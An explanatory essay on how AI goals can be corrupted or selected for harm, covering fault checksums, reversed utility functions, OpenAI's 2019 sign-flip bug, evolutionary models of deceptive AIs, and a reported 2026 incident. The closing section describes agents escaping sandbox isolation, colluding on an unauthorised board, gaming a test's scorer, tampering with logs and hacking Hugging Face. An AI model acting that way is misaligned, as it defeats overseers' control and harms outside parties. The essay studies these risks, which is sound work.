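Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. A checksum can catch errors in these multiplications as well as in stored data. Suppose a computer multiplies a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct answer has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), so its columns add up to 62 and 72. A checker can work out these totals separately. It adds up the columns of the first matrix, which gives 4 and 6, and multiplies them by the second matrix:

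4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62

4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

If a fault changed the 50 to 58, the second column would add up to 80, and the checker would report a mismatch. The extra work is small for a large matrix, because the checker multiplies only one additional row.

Huang and colleagues estimate that checking less than a third of a model's matrix calculations would prevent 80% to 90% of the accuracy lost to the faults they injected. But checksums didn't detect errors reliably when Ma and colleagues tried them on the real faulty machines. Ma's result is probably the better guide to faulty machines in a data centre, since real defects don't always behave like a single random bit flip. Rounding in this kind of arithmetic also causes small mismatches even without a fault, so a checker has to ignore some of them.

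Ma and colleagues think repeating calculations may be the best way to detect errors. They suggest using a spare group of machines that repeats the work of one other group at each training step and compares the results. If there were a thousand groups and the spare checked them in turn, a machine that became permanently faulty could go unchecked for nearly a thousand steps.

When a model answers questions, an option that takes less computation is to generate the first word of each answer twice, since an error there can make the rest of the answer wrong. Huang and colleagues found that this caught 82% of the faults that would have lowered accuracy and delayed the first word by only about 3%. If the two copies disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is correct, so the system has to start again or generate a third copy and take a vote.

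These checks take far fewer resources than inspecting an AI's goal and don't require anyone to understand it. They should make accidental damage a minor threat to an approved goal, provided that operators use them. But they only confirm that the hardware ran the program correctly, so they would also protect a program with a reversed goal.

### Why damage might produce malice

There are many more ways to break an AI than to make it malicious and still competent. Damage makes an AI dangerously malicious only if it changes the AI's goal while preserving its knowledge and ability to plan. Random damage to a language model's weights is unlikely to do this, because the weights that shape its goals also support its other abilities. An AI with a separate utility function is more vulnerable, since a fault can reverse the function and leave everything else intact.

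Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, considers the worst case of such a reversal. He defines a hyperexistential risk as an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone, such as an AI keeping people alive to make them suffer. Suppose designers write down a function V that captures human values exactly, and build an AI that maximises it. An AI that maximises −V would have almost the same design, but it would try to bring about whatever people most want to avoid.

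V also creates a blackmail risk. The most effective threat against an AI that cares about V is the outcome that scores lowest on V, so describing that outcome precisely could make it more likely that somebody brings it about.

An obvious fix is to add a decoy term W to the AI's original utility function V, so that it becomes U = V + W. W makes some harmless event the worst possible outcome. In Yudkowsky's example, the event is the existence of a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code on it. If a cosmic ray reversed U, the AI would fill the universe with these papers, which would still be a catastrophe, but no worse than filling it with paperclips. A blackmailer would also threaten to produce the papers instead of making people suffer.

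However, the AI would have reason to remove the decoy. Suppose it is building a successor and estimates a one-in-a-million chance that a fault will reverse the successor's goal. With the decoy, a reversed successor would produce the papers, which the AI's present function scores at −1,000,000. Without it, a reversed successor would make people suffer, which scores only −10,000. Keeping the decoy has an expected loss of 1 and deleting it has an expected loss of 0.01, so the AI deletes it. The AI usually has reason to keep its present goal, but here the papers are a danger only because its function scores them so low.

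Yudkowsky considers choosing an event that people don't care about but that would sometimes happen unless prevented. The AI would then have a reason to keep W, because it would want its successor to go on preventing the event. The designers would need to make prevention easy and set the size of W carefully, or the AI might neglect human values to concentrate on W.

Armstrong has suggested a utility function that leads to the same outcome when reversed. The AI controls a trivial switch X, which it can set to 1 or −1, and its score is X × U, where U is always between 0 and 1. Suppose the plant AI's U is 1 for treating the waste and 0 for poisoning the wells. Normally, the AI sets X to 1 and treats the waste, which scores 1. If a fault makes it seek the lowest score, it sets X to −1 and still treats the waste, which scores −1.

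Neither this design nor the decoy would help if the fault reversed only part of the function. If V became −V but W stayed the same, the AI would avoid making the papers and still pursue the worst outcome for people. The flipped welfare weight in the chemical plant is a partial reversal.

### Leaving out the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky prefers not to give an early AI a full account of human values, especially the parts that describe fates worse than death. The AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any effects that its operators hadn't approved. It wouldn't need to know which effects were worst, so even a version with its goal reversed couldn't work out which outcomes people would consider worse than death.

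A randomly damaged goal could still lead an AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky accepts that any AI powerful enough to save the world is probably close in design to one that would destroy it. He compares this to a calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17 to get 34, though its design is very close to that of one that gets −34. People don't worry about that closeness and simply try to prevent the error. He thinks designers may have to treat the ordinary risk of extinction in the same way. Far fewer simple goals would lead an AI to keep people alive and suffering, so designers can try to stay far away from those.

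This conflicts with the idea that a filter should approve only goals that include an accurate account of human values. If a fault reversed the chess robot's goal, the robot would try to play badly. It might still seize resources, but it would have no interest in human suffering. A goal that described human welfare perfectly would have much better results than the chess goal if it worked as intended, and much worse results if reversed. An authority would have to weigh a large improvement in the normal case against a tiny chance of something terrible, and a rule that forbids malicious goals provides no way to do that.

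One reader of Arbital, the site that published Yudkowsky's article, objected that an AI without this information wouldn't distinguish between causing extinction and causing something worse. If one plan had a 1% risk of extinction and another had a 1% risk of the worse outcome, the AI would have no reason to prefer the first. The reader added that the AI would refuse to help a severely ill person who begs to die. The objection is strongest against an AI that makes such choices by itself. An AI with limited tasks could leave these choices to its operators, if it had time to ask.

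Another reader doubted that an AI could learn what people value without also learning what they hate, because finding out that someone values being free from pain requires comparing it with being in pain. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this problem in his article by suggesting that an AI could learn from examples in which people label death and everything worse than death "bad", without ranking them. He admits that the AI might still work out the ranking from other information. A modern language model is trained on a great deal of text about torture, so it would know about the worst outcomes even if its objective left them out.

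### The reversed reward at OpenAI

The 2019 bug at OpenAI inverted the goal of a real AI system, though the cause was a coding error, not damaged hardware. The company was training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights, to continue text in a cheerful style. People chose the best of four continuations at a time, and a reward model trained to predict their choices supplied the reward.

The training objective also penalized the model for drifting too far from the original model's way of writing. Without such a penalty, a model can earn a high reward with text that no longer reads like natural language. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that a code change reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals presumably cancelled out for the penalty,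 because the model still wrote natural language while optimizing for the lowest possible ratings.

OpenAI had told its raters to give very low ratings to anything sexually explicit. The model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening text was innocent. The researchers were asleep while this happened and noticed only after training had finished. They suggest that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any assembly-line worker stop production, could have prevented it by letting the raters stop the training themselves.

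*Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a question on the forum LessWrong, cites the incident as a reason to doubt that the worst outcomes would require a "negative miracle". The bug does show that a system can keep its abilities when its goal is reversed. A brief hardware fault would be less likely to have this effect, because it might reverse the reward for only one training step. The bug reversed it at every step, so training shaped the whole model around the reversed goal. A flipped sign in the stored reward code could have the same effect as the bug, but only until somebody reloaded a clean copy.

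The mistake was also easy to notice, since anyone who read a few lines of the output would have known something was wrong. A developer who tests a model before release should catch an error this obvious, unless the model is capable enough to hide it. The risk is greater if an AI keeps learning after release. A programmer could then reverse the meaning of one entry in its database, and the AI would start learning the opposite of its approved goal while people were relying on it.

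## How a rare harmful goal spreads or dies out in a population

A single AI may be very unlikely to end up with a malicious goal, but in a large population even rare failures have many chances to happen. Their effect depends on how many copies or successors the harmful AIs leave compared with the harmless ones.

### The chance of at least one exception

Suppose N AIs run for T years, and each has a probability p of turning malicious in any given year. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least one AI turns malicious is

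1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

If each AI independently has a one in a hundred million chance per year of developing a harmful goal, the chance that at least one of a million AIs develops one within ten years is about 9.5%. With a hundred million AIs, it is over 99.99%. To keep the ten-year chance for a million AIs down to 1%, the yearly risk per AI would have to be about one in a billion.

As with release tests, a record with no failures couldn't confirm a figure that low. Even if the risk were 30 times higher than in the example, a million AIs would have about a 5% chance of running for ten years without a failure.

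Copies of one design share its flaws, so real AIs don't fail independently. Suppose the million AIs consist of 100 designs with 10,000 copies each, and every design has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden flaw that makes all its copies malicious in the same situation. The chance that at least one design is flawed is 1 − 0.999^100, which is again about 9.5%. But a flawed design produces 10,000 malicious AIs at once, whereas independent failures would usually have produced only one.

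The strict version of the proposal fails whether there is one malicious AI in a million or 10,000 with the same malicious goal. The modest version could still work with only one, which would probably be weak, but 10,000 might work together.

An authority could require more variety among designs. With 10,000 designs of 100 copies each, about ten designs would be flawed on average. The expected number of malicious AIs would be 1,000, the same as with fewer designs, but they would be very unlikely to make up a large share of the population. Variety therefore helps if the aim is to limit that share, but it makes keeping out every malicious AI almost impossible.

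### Builders outside the restriction

These figures cover only AIs that pass through the filter. Suppose 1,000 builders ignore it, and each has a 1% chance per year of making a malicious AI. Together they would make about ten a year, compared with about one a century from the million approved AIs in the first example, so a more accurate filter would hardly change the total.

The main laws on frontier AI regulate how developers manage risk, which is easier to inspect than a model's goals. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Neither law requires developers to submit a utility function or get a goal approved.

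Even a law that did regulate goals would be hard to enforce for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain at home. Work on emergent misalignment suggests that a little careless fine-tuning can make a model hostile. Open-weight models are usually somewhat weaker than the best closed ones, which is some support for the modest version, as long as the gap lasts and the weaker AIs don't multiply faster.

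### Selection and faulty copying

Biologists use the Price equation to work out how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives it in this form:

z̄(t+1) − z̄(t) = Cov(f/⟨f⟩, z) + Σ x_sel(n) × (z′(n) − z(n))

Here z(n) is the amount of the trait in AIs of type n, and z̄ is its average over the population. An AI's fitness f is the number of copies or successors it leaves, and ⟨f⟩ is the average fitness. The covariance, Cov, is positive if AIs with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. In the sum, x_sel(n) is type n's share of the population after selection, and z′(n) is the average amount of the trait in that type's successors.

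The derivation splits each generation into two steps. First, selection multiplies each type's share of the population by f/⟨f⟩, and the covariance term is the resulting change in the average. Then successors may differ from their parents, and the sum adds up those differences.

Suppose z is 1 for malicious AIs and 0 for sound ones, so that its average, z̄, is the malicious share of the population, which starts at 1%. A sound AI leaves one copy on average and a malicious one leaves 0.9, perhaps because operators sometimes notice and delete malicious AIs. One in every 1,000 copies of a sound AI turns out malicious. Selection then lowers the malicious share by 0.099 percentage points, and faulty copying raises it by the same amount, so it stays at 1%. The table shows results for other values.

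| Copies that a malicious AI leaves for each one that a sound AI leaves | Share of sound AIs' copies that turn malicious | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 1,000 | The malicious share settles at 1% |
| 0.9 | 1 in a million | It settles at 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 1 in a million | It rises by about 1 in a million per generation at first |
| 1.1 | None, but one AI in a million is malicious at the start | It reaches half the population after 145 generations |

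Filtering and better protection against faults can both lower the rate at which new malicious AIs appear. If malicious AIs leave fewer copies than sound ones, that disadvantage keeps them rare, even if the filter isn't very good. If they leave more, a filter that lets even one through only delays their spread. The delay could be short, since 145 generations would take 145 years if each lasted a year, but less than five months if each lasted a day.

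The AI design that copies itself fastest doesn't always spread the most. Suppose a malicious design makes three copies of itself in each generation, but only half work, while a sound design makes two copies and 90% work. The malicious design leaves an average of 1.5 working copies and the sound one leaves 1.8, so the sound design comes to outnumber the malicious one. Biologists call a similar effect "survival of the flattest", and Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed it. Careful copying could therefore help a sound AI compete, besides protecting its goal.

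### What competition favours

Hendrycks thinks selection will favour selfish AIs. According to *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, he starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. Individuals must differ, their differences must affect how many successors they leave, and successors must resemble their parents. AI systems meet all three. Companies build many different models, some models spread more widely than others, and new models inherit a lot from old ones.

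Natural selection usually produces creatures that look after themselves at others' expense. Altruism evolves mainly between relatives or when the helper can expect something in return. Hendrycks doubts that either exception would protect people from AIs that were better than humans at everything, because they would not be our relatives and would gain little from our help. He also expects AIs to go through generations far faster than any animal, so selection could change them quickly.

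In the chemical plant example, a benign AI treats the waste and gets an output of 10, an indifferent one dumps it and gets 12, and a malicious one poisons the wells and gets 9. If each kind spreads in proportion to its output, and the population starts out 98% benign, 1% indifferent and 1% malicious, then after 50 generations about 99% of the AIs are indifferent and fewer than one in a million are malicious. The malicious AIs die out because poisoning the wells lowers their output. A fine for dumping worth more than 2 units of output would make the indifferent AIs decline too.

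Hendrycks's argument mostly supports worrying about indifferent goals. But malice would spread if harming others helped an AI compete, as Macé and colleagues fear it might. For example, the malicious AI's low output might not matter if poisoning the wells also closed a competitor's plant.

### Breeding and going feral

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding does too. People have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and a dog that attacks people often has no more puppies, because its owners have it put down or stop it from breeding. This kind of selection produces whatever traits the breeder wants, which can include aggression, as in fighting dogs. The military could likewise breed AIs to be lethal, so Boudry and Friederich warn that a domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe.

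An animal is usually considered domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are still domesticated because people decide which models to develop and release. AIs now write much of the code for their successors, which gives them influence over what the next generation is like but not over whether anyone runs it.

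An animal goes feral when it escapes this control. A feral AI would copy itself without permission and compete with others for computing time and money. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry argues that feral AI would also be hard to eradicate, because whatever best survives attempts to destroy it goes on to reproduce. In centuries of trying, people have eradicated only one infectious human disease, smallpox.

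*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, makes much the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. They think AI systems capable of genuine evolution may soon emerge from current trends. In a statement from the research network HUN-REN, Müller says the history of life suggests such systems would be particularly hard to control. Boudry replied that such systems are still some way off. According to his *What Does AI Want*, the three answered that serious experts share the worry about catastrophic harm and that society should therefore apply the precautionary principle.

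The disagreement is partly about timing. Both sides think feral AIs would be dangerous and that the way to prevent them is to control reproduction. A rule about who may copy an AI could therefore matter more than a filter on its goals, because a malicious AI that can't reproduce remains a single AI.

Another reply to Hendrycks is that digital copying can be nearly perfect. Evolution needs some variation, and Boudry and Friederich ask where it would come from in AIs. Animal and plant cells make at most about one uncorrected error per ten billion DNA letters copied in each generation, but a computer can copy much more accurately. Suppose one copy of an AI in 1,000 is corrupted, and a checksum misses one corrupted copy in 4.3 billion. Only about one copy in 4 trillion would then have an undetected error. Most computer viruses spread without evolving because every copy is the same.

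This is a good reply to the idea that copying errors will gradually turn AIs selfish. It doesn't cover changes that people or AIs make on purpose, which are the main source of variation in AI. New versions come from retraining and redesign, often with large changes in a single step. Developers also borrow methods and data from each other, so a flaw in a popular dataset could appear in several unrelated designs at once. Boudry and Friederich think such borrowing and planning make AI development less like natural selection. They may be right, but borrowing would also undo some of the protection that an authority hoped to get from variety.

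### When tests reward deception

Breeders can select only for what they can observe. If they judge AIs by a test, they will also favour AIs that pass the test without having the quality it is supposed to measure. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studied how this might develop over many generations.

In the simulation, each model holds a set of "beliefs". Each belief has a true value to the world and an alignment signal, which is how good it looks to evaluators. A belief is deceptive if its true value is negative but its signal is positive. Models with better test scores are more likely to be parents of the next generation, and a setting β controls how strongly the scores matter. At β = 15, a model that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 4.5 times as likely to be chosen as a parent.

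In the simplest version, Eicher draws the two numbers from a pair of bell curves with a correlation of ρ. Before any selection, the deceptive share of all beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

If the signal is unrelated to the true value (ρ = 0), a quarter of beliefs are deceptive. The share falls to about 17% at ρ = 0.5, about 10% at ρ = 0.8, and zero at ρ = 1.

With ρ = 0, selection then raised the share of deceptive beliefs from the expected 25% to an average of 34.7% by the end of the runs. The test removed beliefs that looked bad, and many of those that remained looked good but were harmful. With ρ = 1, no deceptive beliefs survived. The final share depended little on how strongly the scores affected selection, so evaluators would have gained very little by trusting an unreliable test slightly less.

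A more elaborate version draws beliefs from three clusters, one benign, one neutral and one deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied a tenth of the beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up 31.8% of the final population. Comparing these two figures overstates the effect of selection, because some beliefs from the neutral cluster also look good and do harm, so the deceptive share started above a tenth. The earlier rise from 25% to 34.7% is a fairer measure of that effect.

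Eicher then allowed mutation by occasionally swapping one of a model's beliefs for another. At β = 15, this raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. Yet the models' true value was slightly lower under strong selection than under weak selection. Mutation gave the models new ways to score well, and the evaluators couldn't distinguish the good ways from the bad.

Improving the tests helped, but not always. When Eicher had the evaluators rewrite their questions to target common deceptive beliefs, the models' true value fell. Evaluators who gradually got better at recognising true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, though test scores also dropped. Combining mutation, new questions and better evaluators worked best, lowering the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raising true value with no clear loss in test scores. Eicher didn't try the changes in pairs, so two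 of them might have done as well as all three.

These beliefs are pairs of random numbers, which are very different from the goals of a real AI. The simulation is useful mainly as an answer to Boudry and Friederich. They argue that an AI that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness first evolved. In Eicher's simulation, deceptive beliefs spread just because they score highly on the test, without any model planning to deceive anyone.

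### Harris's tree of designs

Harris reaches a similar conclusion by proof. Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, but an AI that designs its successor can change almost everything in one step. Harris therefore models the possible designs as an endlessly branching tree in which no design recurs. Each AI has a fixed probability of producing each of its possible successors. People control the fitness function, which determines how much computing power each AI's successors get.

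Without further assumptions, fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. If every AI designs a single successor that is slightly less fit than itself, fitness can fall towards zero forever. A family's long-run growth rate, which Harris calls the lineage exponent, determines its success. Suppose one family doubles every generation, and another alternates between tripling and staying the same size. After one generation, the second family leads by 3 to 2. After ten, it has grown 243-fold and the first has grown 1,024-fold. A harmful AI that spreads fast at first can therefore still die out if its successors do badly.

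Harris then adds a condition called η-locking. Every AI must have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. Harris proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, almost the whole population will eventually have a fitness close to the highest of any reachable design.

The proof compares growth rates. Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and η is 10%. A locked line with that fitness doubles each generation. Designs that aren't locked lose at least a tenth of their successors to locked lines, so as a group they can grow at most 1.8-fold per generation. After 50 generations, the locked line's size relative to theirs has grown by a factor of nearly 200. Locked lines with lower fitness also fall behind.

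An authority might well want something like locking, since it keeps exact copies of designs that have already passed the filter. But the theorem shows that the fittest designs will take over, and they are the best designs only if fitness measures the right thing.

Harris divides an AI's fitness into two parts, one from being useful and one from deceiving the people who judge it. The parts add together, and AIs inherit them separately. Under η-locking with bounded fitness, the population moves towards the maximum of both. Suppose the most useful honest AI has a fitness of 8, and an equally useful one gets 3 more by misleading its evaluators. The ratio of deceptive to honest AIs then grows by a factor of 11/8 each generation. If one AI in a million were deceptive at the start, deceptive AIs would become the majority within 44 generations, even if none of them had a malicious goal.

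The result depends on deception bringing a net benefit. If evaluators caught deceptive AIs often enough and then refused them computing power, honest AIs would be fitter. Harris doesn't model evaluators who learn, or AIs that communicate or combine their designs.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. That would remove the reward for deceiving people, but Harris acknowledges that AIs could still find ways to cheat on the task.

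Harris also shows why the strict version of the filter is so demanding. If an AI's average usefulness changes smoothly with its fitness and can't fall below some limit, the population's usefulness settles at the level that goes with the highest fitness, so a few bad AIs make no difference in the long run. But if a single bad AI could cause unlimited harm, even a tiny share of bad AIs could outweigh everything the others do.

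### Whether sound AIs could contain a harmful one

So far the sound AIs have only competed with the harmful ones. They could also look for harmful AIs and shut them down, or alert people who can.

Suppose a malicious AI tries to copy itself. Other AIs catch it first with probability c. If they don't, it makes two copies and stops, and each copy then tries the same thing. On average, each malicious AI leaves 2(1 − c) copies.

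| Chance of catching each AI before it copies itself | Average number of copies it leaves | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.2 | One time in three, the line never dies out |
| 60% | 0.8 | The line always dies out, after five AIs on average |
| 99% | 0.02 | The line nearly always ends with the first AI |

The defenders need only a success rate above 50% to end every outbreak in this example. This is the best argument for the modest version of the filter, because a filter that makes outbreaks rare and a defence that keeps them small can make up for each other's failures.

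But this kind of defence works only if the defenders don't share the first AI's flaw. If they are copies of the same flawed design, whatever turned the first AI malicious may turn them malicious too. They also have to find the harmful AI before it does serious damage, and a single AI with the right access might cause such damage without copying itself.

In *Handicapped Superintelligence*, Tim Tyler argues that almost any goal could last if one AI were powerful enough to control all the others, because it could decide which of them multiplied. Without such an AI, Tyler expects most goals to be a handicap. An AI that has to look after people can't devote itself entirely to spreading, and may lose to one that can. The same reasoning applies to malice, because an AI that uses resources to hurt people has fewer left for spreading.

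A dominant AI would solve the problem of competition by making everything depend on one goal. There would be only one AI to check, but if its goal were wrong from the start or became wrong later, no other AI would be strong enough to stop it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a real population of OpenAI's AI agents had the chance to contain harmful conduct during a cybersecurity test, but many of them joined in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe this in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

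About 1,200 agents were running in separate sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep them apart, but they found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), they had a method of cheating on the whole test within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. They also hacked into Hugging Face as part of this effort.

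noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives the scale. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their motive, as far as the investigators could reconstruct it, was to find out how the scoring system worked. That isn't malice. The agents seem to have wanted a good score, and to have given too little weight to the company they broke into, much like the chemical-plant AI that dumps its waste.

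It's also unlikely that the conduct spread through changes in the agents' weights. Taking a test doesn't normally alter a model's weights, but an agent could adopt the method of cheating as soon as it read about it. The Price equation applies to the spread of methods as well as of AIs, since a method that works, or seems to, gets more imitators. A filter that had approved all of these agents would not have affected this process unless it also controlled what they could read.

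The LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation* includes the reasoning of one agent that noticed what another agent was doing, called it malicious and decided not to take part. The attack continued without it. An AI that refuses to join a harmful plan reduces the number of participants by one, but to contain the plan, it must also warn somebody or intervene.

The incident also shows how hard it could be for defenders to know what is happening. According to noze, the investigators found spoofing in 7% of the transcripts they examined. An AI that monitored the others by reading their records would sometimes have read false ones.

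The incident is less clear evidence that harmful conduct spreads between agents. If the agents were copies of the same model, or of closely related ones, many may already have been inclined to cheat, and the board may have given them only a better method. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour. If training did reinforce it, the same flaw showed up in hundreds of agents at once, and retraining might fix it. Keeping agents apart matters more if they mainly learned to cheat from each other. Developers could find out by giving identical agents the same test with and without a message board and counting how many cheat.
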